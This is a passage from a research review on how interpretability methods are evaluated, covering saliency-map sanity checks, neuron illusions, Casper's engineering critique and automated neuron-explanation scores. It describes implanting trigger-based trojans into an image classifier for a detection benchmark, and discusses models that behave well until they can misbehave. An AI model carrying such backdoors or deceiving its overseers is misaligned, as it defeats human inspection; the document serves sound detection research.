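Ten systems with five raters each are too few to establish this. If later systems had nearly equal scores, the correlation could also have fallen without any Goodhart effect, because small differences are mostly noise. The ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they measure how good an explanation seems to a reader, not whether it is faithful. Raters found seven of the ten real systems more usable than the official correct answers with their official supporting sentences.

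Schuff and colleagues recommend that researchers report several scores without averaging them and periodically check each against human judgements. The wrapper raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together, so reporting several scores helps only if they have different weaknesses. Zhou and Shah instead want researchers to show that people with an explanation perform a useful task better than people without one, such as finding a spurious pattern in a model or auditing it for fairness. They acknowledge that recent studies cast doubt on whether current explanations help with any of these tasks.

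## Interpretability findings accepted without a task to test them

Hsia and colleagues showed that an explanation can score well without containing any information about the model. Supporters of task tests reply that interpretability researchers also made mistakes, often serious ones, when they accepted explanations because they made sense, without scoring them. Much of the evidence for this comes from four studies in which a standard method produced a convincing account that failed under closer examination.

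### Saliency maps of networks that had learned nothing

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Most methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Researchers often chose between methods by whether the maps looked right, for example whether the map traced a bird's outline when the classifier recognised a bird.

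In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the classifier at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. It took seventeen steps to replace them all. Along the way, they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

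When the network's weights were randomized, maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Maps from a third group of methods, which roughly multiply the gradient by the image, still showed the bird after several blocks were randomized. Their pattern of positive and negative contributions had lost all correlation with the original almost immediately, but someone looking at the pictures could easily have missed this.

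In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so a network could only memorise them and had to guess on new images. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images very similar to some saliency maps. The edges in a photograph mostly belong to the object in it, so an edge map looks like a sensible explanation.

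The verdict on guided backpropagation is less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. Its experiments used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues' more general finding, that nobody can judge a saliency map by looking at it, still holds.

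### A neuron with three meanings

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers commonly collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this with neurons in the last layer of BERT. The pattern they found for neuron 221 changed with the dataset. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only the Quora results could easily have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

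Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 4 of 29 sets drawn at random, so they were not just imagining the patterns. They also both found one in 27 of 33 sets that strongly activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 patterns.

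Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. Going far enough in almost any direction therefore leads to a cluster of similar sentences, but the cluster differs between datasets. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, with one reporting 23 patterns in 24 sets and another 23 in 40.

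Some directions had a stable meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of neurons and common words examined, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four datasets, far more than expected by chance. A reader cannot identify these neurons from a list of top sentences from one dataset.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Nobody knows exactly how BERT works, so Bolukbasi and colleagues could show that the interpretations conflicted but not which one was right. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had avoided this difficulty by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and applied popular neuroscience methods while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders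 and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, but an incautious researcher could have concluded from the results that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

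The other methods had similar results. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the transistors they examined was directly related to it. A statistical method for inferring influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, where it keeps intermediate results, but missed some of the influence in the other direction. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and one of which matched its switching between reading and writing memory.

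These last findings are true, but they are very different from what a student of electrical engineering learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. It does this with adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. None of the methods recovered that organisation. Jonas and Kording concede that they applied the methods naively and that the games were poor experiments. Removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation.

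### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) reported an equivalent result for language models. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

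One likely reason a probe can tell positive from negative reviews in a random network is that even a random network assigns different numbers to different words. A review containing "awful" will have different activations from one containing "superb", and a probe with enough labels can learn to tell them apart. Probing researchers had already met this problem and devised control tasks for it. Méloux and colleagues list similar failures for most other methods, including sparse autoencoders that appear to find interpretable features in random networks.

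Their first remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and count the copies that score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1).

Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies (B = 20). Probes for parts of speech still passed the test in the middle layers, though by smaller margins than a comparison with guessing had suggested. In another language model, probes for the location of places passed in the final layers. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer reaches the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. The sentiment result therefore does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, and the later layers did show a rising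 trend.

Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that more than one explanation usually fits what researchers record from a network. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data. If two values predict the same data, researchers can't tell which is correct, however much data they collect. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable in this sense.

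Suppose a network answers "yes" if either of two pathways, A and B, is active, and both are active on every test input. Three explanations predict every test answer correctly: A produces the answer, B produces it, or either one is enough. If a researcher disables A, the network still answers "yes", which refutes the first explanation. Disabling B refutes the second. If the unmodified network and the two interventions count equally, the three explanations have error rates of 1/3, 1/3 and 0. But a researcher who considers only explanations with a single pathway will find two that are equally good, and may publish whichever the software happens to return.

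For this reason, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to specify three things in advance: the questions an explanation has to answer (μ), the kinds of explanation they will consider (E), and a measure of error (D). The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest expected error,

L(e) = E over q from μ of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q).

The task is identifiable if only one explanation reaches the minimum, apart from differences that do not matter. If several do, researchers should report that uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues present this framework as tentative, and it does not specify which questions to ask. Its value therefore depends on whether researchers can find choices of μ, E and D that make the task both identifiable and interesting.

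### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already asked for something simpler. They argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that they should state hypotheses specific enough to be wrong. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves, and they improve the hypothesis in stages:

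1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network functions. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding such neurons would not show that the network needs them.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
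4. Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies instead on combinations of neurons, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

Researchers had found a single "sentiment neuron" in a language network, but according to Leavitt and Morcos, removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. In their own earlier work, Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks under a penalty for neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks worked with few such neurons, and some performed better.

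Later work meets this standard more often, but not reliably. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal and mechanistic studies now tend to offer weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, but that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once or have different effects on similar inputs. They also describe an imaginary translation model whose training data include male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron in it causes the model to choose the masculine form in Spanish. The model is biased if this neuron detects doctors, but not if it detects men. Intervening on the neuron confirms that it matters in either case, so only inputs unlike the training data, such as men who are not doctors, can settle what it represents.

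### Research without a scoreboard

In a short note on method, Zach Furman explains why such mistakes last so long. People who build more capable models have public benchmarks, which expose bad ideas quickly even when the statistics behind them are weak. Interpretability researchers inherited the same fast, informal habits, but no benchmark measures whether they have understood a network's internals. Furman therefore thinks they have to build their own safeguards. Before publishing, they should ask how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it. He counts saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders among the methods that attracted too much enthusiasm, though he thinks the last two may still be useful.

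An InterpBench developer replied that researchers could create the missing benchmark by testing their methods on networks with known mechanisms, like those in InterpBench. Jonas and Kording had likewise recommended testing methods on their chip. Furman agreed that this was valuable but pointed out that networks forced to learn a known mechanism may not resemble ordinary ones, while researchers who train a network normally cannot be sure it learned the mechanism they expected. A high score on such a benchmark is useful evidence, but he would not trust it enough to drop the other precautions.

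Another commenter objected that researchers often substitute a goal such as predicting a network's behaviour, which anyone can already do by running the network. This objection is too strong, because running a network only shows what it does on the inputs people think to try. But it does apply to task metrics that allow displacement.

### Whether a task metric would have caught the errors

Researchers found these errors by randomising weights, changing the dataset, or working on a machine they already understood, not by seeing a method lose on a leaderboard. These cases are good evidence for controls, but they support task metrics only if a task would have exposed the same errors.

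A downstream task probably would not have exposed the problem in several of these cases. Some researchers had scored saliency maps by how well they locate the object in a picture, but a map that merely follows edges might also score well, since the edges often belong to the object. A detector built on neuron 221 might correctly identify Quora questions about songs, and testing it on new Quora questions would not show whether the neuron responds to the same thing in other text. The list of transistors that only Donkey Kong needs would let someone disable that game and leave Space Invaders running, but it doesn't explain how either game works.

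The dead salmon is an even more awkward example for supporters of task metrics, because a sentiment probe's accuracy is itself a task metric. The score was real, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as evidence of what the network had learned. Méloux and colleagues credit ordinary benchmarks with most of the progress in AI and write that these benchmarks "ask an identifiable question", but that question is how well a model performs on a given task, not what mechanism it uses.

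The probe's score no longer looked impressive once Méloux and colleagues compared it with a random-network baseline. A random network is the right baseline for a claim about learning, as an edge detector is for a claim about saliency. People who favour task metrics also insist on baselines, so the two camps want nearly the same thing here. These comparisons require a number, but not a leaderboard or a practical application.

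A practical task did expose one of the failures. If saliency maps explain a network's decisions, people who see them should be better at predicting what the network will do. Leavitt and Morcos describe two studies that tested this. In one, the maps did not improve people's predictions about a network that answers questions about images. In the other, they helped only slightly. Researchers who had required such a test from the start would have had reason to doubt the maps without knowing anything about random weights. But they would not have learned whether the maps were wrong or people could not make use of correct ones.

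## The engineer's critique of 2023 and its test with implanted faults

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wanted interpretability researchers to judge their methods by whether the explanations help someone do a job, as in the test that saliency maps failed. In February 2023 he began a series of twelve blog posts with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023). A database at the time listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, but Casper saw a wide gap between this research and what engineers used. He called the research "not very productive" and thought it might stay that way, though he admitted that he had worded this to provoke a response.

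He expected more because test sets can miss faults such as bias or deception, and sometimes reward them. Interpretability tools are supposed to expose these faults, so by then they should have been helping people find them.

### The critique

Casper judges an interpretation by how useful it is. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates a neuron, and it looks like a dog. The idea that the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis. If photographs of dogs also activate the neuron, the evidence is stronger, but the neuron may still be doing something more complicated. Casper starts to take the interpretation seriously when the researcher does something with it, such as removing the neuron and testing the network again.

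Casper used Goodhart's law to criticise researchers who trust their intuition. If they favour easily understood explanations, the field will select methods that explain simple mechanisms, which may not help with hard problems. If they publish only their best examples, it will select methods that do well in the best case, although safety depends on the average or worst case. Using numbers does not solve this, because researchers often score a method on the quantity they trained it to optimise, or invent a new measure for each paper and can pick one that makes their method look good. Casper admitted that he had relied on proxy measures himself.

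To avoid hand-picking examples, he searched the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, for the word "interpretability" in the title. He found four and thought none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. One claimed its results were "obviously better" than the alternatives. The selection was fair, but the sample is tiny. Even if half of all such papers contained good tests, a random sample of four would include no papers with good tests about one time in sixteen.

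Casper was especially critical of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the steps a network computes. He thought its researchers chose tasks whose solutions they could easily guess. For example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone. They said the model finds the names, drops any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. Casper tried a different text, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the rule would output Alice, but the model correctly answered Charlie. The rule may well describe what the model does on the sentences Wang and colleagues used, but it does not explain the model's wider ability.

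Studies like this also took experts a lot of work, and Casper saw no hope of scaling them up unless researchers automated the search for hypotheses. He also warned that finding a subnetwork that performs a task may not explain much, since researchers can "train" a network just by deleting the parameters that do not help. He accepted exploratory work and toy models but objected that they took up most of the field's effort.

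Casper proposed benchmarks that test whether a tool helps someone do a useful job, such as predicting how a model will behave on unusual inputs, editing the model to change its behaviour, or replacing it with a simpler program. In a May 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he argued that benchmarks and applications give researchers a signal, even if a muddled one, of whether they are making progress. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged his influence when it turned to proxy tasks in 2025.

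### Replies from other researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that a lack of useful tools need not be a bad sign. He would not be very worried if researchers had a well-argued plan that still lacked some components. He was more concerned about researchers who had only a rough idea that their work must help somehow, because they could allocate their effort badly and have trouble noticing. He thought this was very common.

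Casper answered that he knew of no fleshed-out example of such a plan. Neel Nanda suggested Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. He considered solving superposition an important part of understanding circuits in language models. Lawrence Chan agreed that Anthropic's team was a clear example, because superposition almost entirely blocks the standard approach of treating features as directions.

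This is a good answer to the charge that research without current uses is unproductive, but it commits its supporters to expecting useful results once researchers can separate the features. Greenblatt still thought that the field might already be putting too much effort into interpretability, and he questioned Casper's claim that its importance for safety was uncontroversial.

### Twelve implanted faults

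Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary network's faults, so nobody can tell which ones a tool has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by implanting the faults themselves. A trojan is a fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet, altered a small share of its training data, and trained it for two more passes. This implanted twelve trojans, four of each type:

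- A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley emoji made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- A style trojan responds when the whole image takes on the look of something else. Images in the style of elephant skin became "ice cream" every time.
- A natural-feature trojan responds to an ordinary object in a photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

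Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that synthesise images, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Most of these tools search for an image or patch that pushes the network towards a target answer, such as "cicada". Each tool produced 100 visualisations per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They showed these to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Participants had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

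No tool helped people succeed more than half the time, and the best result was 49%. No tool reliably revealed the style trojans, and there was no compelling evidence that three of the nine tools worked at all. Most of the best tools came from research on how to fool networks. Visualising neurons inside the network helped people less than visualising the output for the target class. People who saw images from all nine tools did best, but the difference was not statistically significant.

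Casper and colleagues also tested sixteen saliency tools on images that already contained the trigger, and most struggled to locate it better than an edge detector did. The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, but people did better and more consistently.

The score is a task metric, but it requires a person to learn something. A detector that flagged every trojaned image without revealing the trigger would not help participants answer, so this benchmark excludes one common form of displacement. However, participants learn only which input causes which error, not how the network computes it. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. They are unsure how much failure on twelve trojans and a multiple-choice survey counts against a tool.

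### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a competition with a $4,000 bounty, which ended in March 2024, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the results. One task was to beat the 49% record with a new method, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so. The other was to identify four secret natural-feature trojans by any means. Entrants knew the wrong answer that each trojan produced but not its trigger. They made these guesses:

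| Entry | Lawn mower (trigger: spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

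The task is difficult because a tool that finds whatever pushes the network towards "punching bag" can find a legitimate clue instead of the implanted one. The guess of boxing gloves is an example, since they often appear with punching bags and the network may have learned that association from ordinary photographs.

Both entries that found all four triggers used a clean network for comparison. Angus Nicolson took a long list of concepts suggested by a language model, measured how much each one affected the trojaned network's score for a class, and looked for those that affected a clean network less. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that fooled the trojaned network without resembling the target class. They also looked for classes that the trojaned network, but not the clean one, confused with the target.

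This is clever engineering, but it takes advantage of how the faults were implanted. A network that acquires a fault during ordinary training usually has no faultless copy to compare it with. The approach would be more useful for a fault that someone introduced by retraining, if the earlier version still existed. Nicolson's method can also work without a clean network if an expert uses it interactively to test hypotheses.

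Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow imposed few assumptions on their images, to avoid producing images that looked sensible but misrepresented what the network had learned. They acknowledged that stronger assumptions might have made the images easier to recognise. Their entry ranked last of the four on the survey task. Hayden Moore's team, which came second, used a diffusion image generator to make its images more interpretable. These results fit the suspicion that the survey rewards recognisable images over faithful ones, but four entries are too few to establish it. Tagade and Rumbelow give another explanation, that strong natural features tended to obscure the trojans.

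The winners found real triggers that nobody had told them about, so they did not game the test. They learned something true about how the network fails, which an engineer could use to repair it. But their methods were tailored to finding a single implanted object that produces a known wrong answer, and they revealed little about the computation that connects the two. Casper and colleagues describe the style trojans as still elusive and do not claim that the scores measure everything researchers want from such tools.

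### A challenge to mechanists

Casper set a separate challenge for people who did want to explain the computation. He invented two rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and asked for the rule and a mechanistic explanation of the network. Because he chose the tasks, researchers could not pick convenient ones. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both. Each basic solution took them about 24 working hours, and testing and writing took several more days.

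The first network labelled images of handwritten digits as 0 or 1. Under Casper's rule, an image got a 1 if it was very similar to or very different from a particular picture of the digit "1", and a 0 if it was in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn examined a layer of 200 neurons and concluded that 48 detected the picture, 31 detected its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. They tested this by causal scrubbing, which replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. About 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

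The second network labelled pairs of numbers by a complicated rule that involved squares, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network applied two filters to each pair and answered 1 only if the pair passed both. When they replaced activations in every way their explanation allowed, about 94% of its labels were still correct, compared with 98.6% for the intact network. But they did not recover Casper's rule and argued that nobody could feasibly work it out from the network, which had mostly memorised its training examples and interpolated between them.

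Casper accepted this solution "with an asterisk". He thought it was evidence against the hope that networks learn neat programs that researchers can extract. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider it a loss, because they had largely found out what the network was doing, which was their goal.

These results show how a score can fail to reflect understanding. Casper had published the picture of the "1" as a hint, and one person used it to find the first rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic analysis. If Casper had scored entries only on recovering the rule, that person would have passed without explaining the network, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have failed the second challenge despite explaining its network well. He avoided both mistakes by asking for an explanation and judging it himself. That works for two small networks but would be hard to do for a public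 leaderboard.

Casper wanted later challenges to be less toy-like and warned researchers not to overfit to benchmarks. Bau Lab continues the tradition with *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series on toy models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, combines two well-studied tasks with two previously unstudied ones, chosen to discourage researchers from making progress only on a narrow set of examples.

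### Segerie's broader objection

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, on which Casper had given feedback. Casper wanted to reform interpretability research so that it produced better tools, but Segerie doubted that even good tools would be the best way to make AI safe. He thought that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

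For example, Nanda had argued that interpretability could help predict future systems, and cited the sudden appearance of induction heads during training. Segerie replied that researchers can see the sudden improvement that accompanies them by measuring the model's errors and testing whether it can copy random text, and that interpretability explains the improvement only afterwards. He was also sceptical of plans to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises guns for a good reason, and a system can be dangerous even if none of its parts is.

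Casper and Segerie disagreed most about deception. Casper told Filan that mechanistic interpretability was one of two approaches uniquely equipped to deal with a model that behaves well until it sees a chance to misbehave. Segerie thought using interpretability to audit models for deception was out of reach, and expected researchers to discover deception by ordinary prompting. He also cited Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it.

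A benchmark could therefore persuade Casper more easily than Segerie, who would also want to know whether someone could get the same result without looking inside the model. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some evidence against Segerie, because it revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed. But he had already questioned whether steering vectors count as interpretability, and using them does not require a detailed account of how a model works.

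### Predictions about sparse autoencoders

The research on superposition that Nanda and Chan had defended led Anthropic to sparse autoencoders. On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would accomplish. He was 99% confident, for example, that people would look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether those inputs seemed coherent, the kind of test he had criticised a year earlier.

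The paper appeared on 21 May. In *EIS XIII*, scasper (2024) praised its "brilliant experiments" but said it had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing", research that serves to make a company look safe, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, stated that the first three of the ten had clearly happened and the rest had not. It asked whether researchers anywhere would publicly accomplish at least eight within a year on a model about as good as Anthropic's, and it resolved to no.

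This supports Casper's complaint that practical results were slow to follow, but not his suspicion about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic had never promised to do the ten things, and a team that sincerely expected superposition to be the main obstacle might well have published the same paper. One commenter who replied to Casper suggested waiting another year to see whether Anthropic tested its approach more rigorously. The commenter also pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but could not have trained sparse autoencoders on so large a model.

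## Scoring automated explanations of neurons

Sparse autoencoders can produce millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. Researchers have therefore automated the step that Casper criticised, in which someone reads the inputs that activate a feature and judges what they have in common. One language model writes an explanation and another tests it, producing an explanation score. Researchers have used these scores to choose explanations, improve the models that write them and compare sparse autoencoders.

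### How the scores work

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The procedure has three steps, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and record the neuron's activation on each token, which is a word or part of a word.
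2. They show GPT-4 the 20 texts that activate the neuron most and ask for a short explanation.
3. They give the explanation to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of the evaluation texts.

The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted activations â across all these tokens:

simulation score = Cov(a, â) / (σ_a × σ_â)

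A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Most neurons rarely fire, so a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron (top-and-random sampling). In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

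Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no questions. A sparse autoencoder's features are silent on almost all text, so an explanation mainly has to get right whether a feature fires at all. Their scores include:

- Detection: a language model reads the explanation and a text, and judges whether the text activates the feature. The score measures how well it separates activating texts from non-activating ones.
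- Fuzzing: the model reads a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the correct examples, the marks show where the feature fires.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. The researchers estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the same open model costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. They also asked people to rate how well explanations of 81 features fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the scores reflected human judgement to some extent. But a rater who sees that an explanation fits one text does not learn how many other texts it would fit.

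### An explanation that is too broad

Suppose a feature fires on "Paris" only when it is a person's name, which accounts for a fifth of the word's uses, and a language model explains the feature as "Paris". A researcher runs the detection test with 100 activating texts and 100 random texts on which the feature does not fire. The scorer answers "yes" to every activating text because each one contains "Paris". If the word appears once in every 20,000 tokens and each text is 32 tokens long, the 100 random texts have only about a 12% chance of containing "Paris" as anything other than a person's name. The scorer will therefore usually reject all the random texts, which gives the explanation a perfect balanced accuracy of 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on non-activating texts.

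The researcher then replaces the random texts with 100 texts in which "Paris" means the city. The scorer answers "yes" to all 200 texts, which is correct for half of them. Balanced accuracy falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

The other two scores have the same weakness. In a fuzzing test, the marks in random texts almost never fall on "Paris". In a simulation test with top-and-random sampling, nearly every "Paris" in the sample activates the feature, so the correlation is close to 1 if the feature always fires with the same strength. Across all text, however, the explanation predicts five times as many activations as there are, so the correlation is only about √(1/5), or 0.45.

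The correct explanation can even score lower than the wrong one. Deciding whether "Paris" is a person's name takes some judgement, and the scorer may get 5% of the uses wrong. The correct explanation then scores (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.975 when the non-activating texts are random, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring explanation will discard it. If the non-activating texts are other uses of "Paris", the correct explanation scores 0.95, well above the wrong one.

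Researchers have seen this in practice. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "stop" fits every text that activates the feature, but also many that don't, and EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased toward such explanations. Bills and colleagues knew of the problem, as their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that explanations were too broad.

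### How the scores became targets

From the beginning, OpenAI treated the score as something to raise. Its summary lists three ways: asking GPT-4 for counterexamples and revising the explanation, using a larger model to write the explanation, and training the explained network with different activation functions, which would change the network itself and not just the explanation. OpenAI also invited other researchers to develop techniques for "generating higher-scoring explanations".

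The OpenAI team also tried explaining directions in the activations instead of single neurons. Atkinson and Feucht describe a procedure that starts with a random direction, has GPT-4 explain it, adjusts the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeats. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This may be a real improvement, because a well-chosen direction may avoid the superposition that makes single neurons hard to explain. But a high score does not show that the network uses the direction.

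Paulo and colleagues proposed using scores as feedback for training explainer models. In 2024, Transluce, an interpretability start-up, fine-tuned its explainer and its simulator. It also had the explainer write several candidate descriptions and kept the best-scoring one.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) optimises against the score more directly. It splits a neuron's behaviour into several meanings and writes an explanation for each. It then gives a language model the previous explanations with their simulation scores and prompts it to write better ones. The model produces eight candidates per round for up to five rounds, and the system keeps the best. This raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.517 to 0.619 in one layer of Gemma 2.

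Part of this gain could be luck. Suppose forty explanations were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score would then be about 0.065 above the average. Liu and colleagues score candidates on text that was not used to write the first explanations, but they do not describe a further test set kept out of the selection.

One NeuronScope example also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a revised explanation is better. An earlier method described a neuron in Llama 3.1 as responding to certain American cities, such as Corvallis, Rolla and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university or state. NeuronScope replaced this with three explanations, one of which covers the names of any populated place in the world, regardless of context. That explanation may be correct, but if the scoring texts contain few place names that the neuron ignores,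 it would score high even if it were wrong.

### Tests of what the scores miss

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. In the observational test, a neuron had to fire on all texts that refer to the concept named in its explanation and on no others. In the intervention test, the network had to use the neuron to represent that concept, so that changing the neuron's activation would affect how the network handled the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect in the second.

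Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, trace the high error rates to top-and-random sampling. They tested 18 measures by damaging a correct list of the inputs that contain a neuron's concept. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and in the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels at random to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, and only five measures clearly passed.

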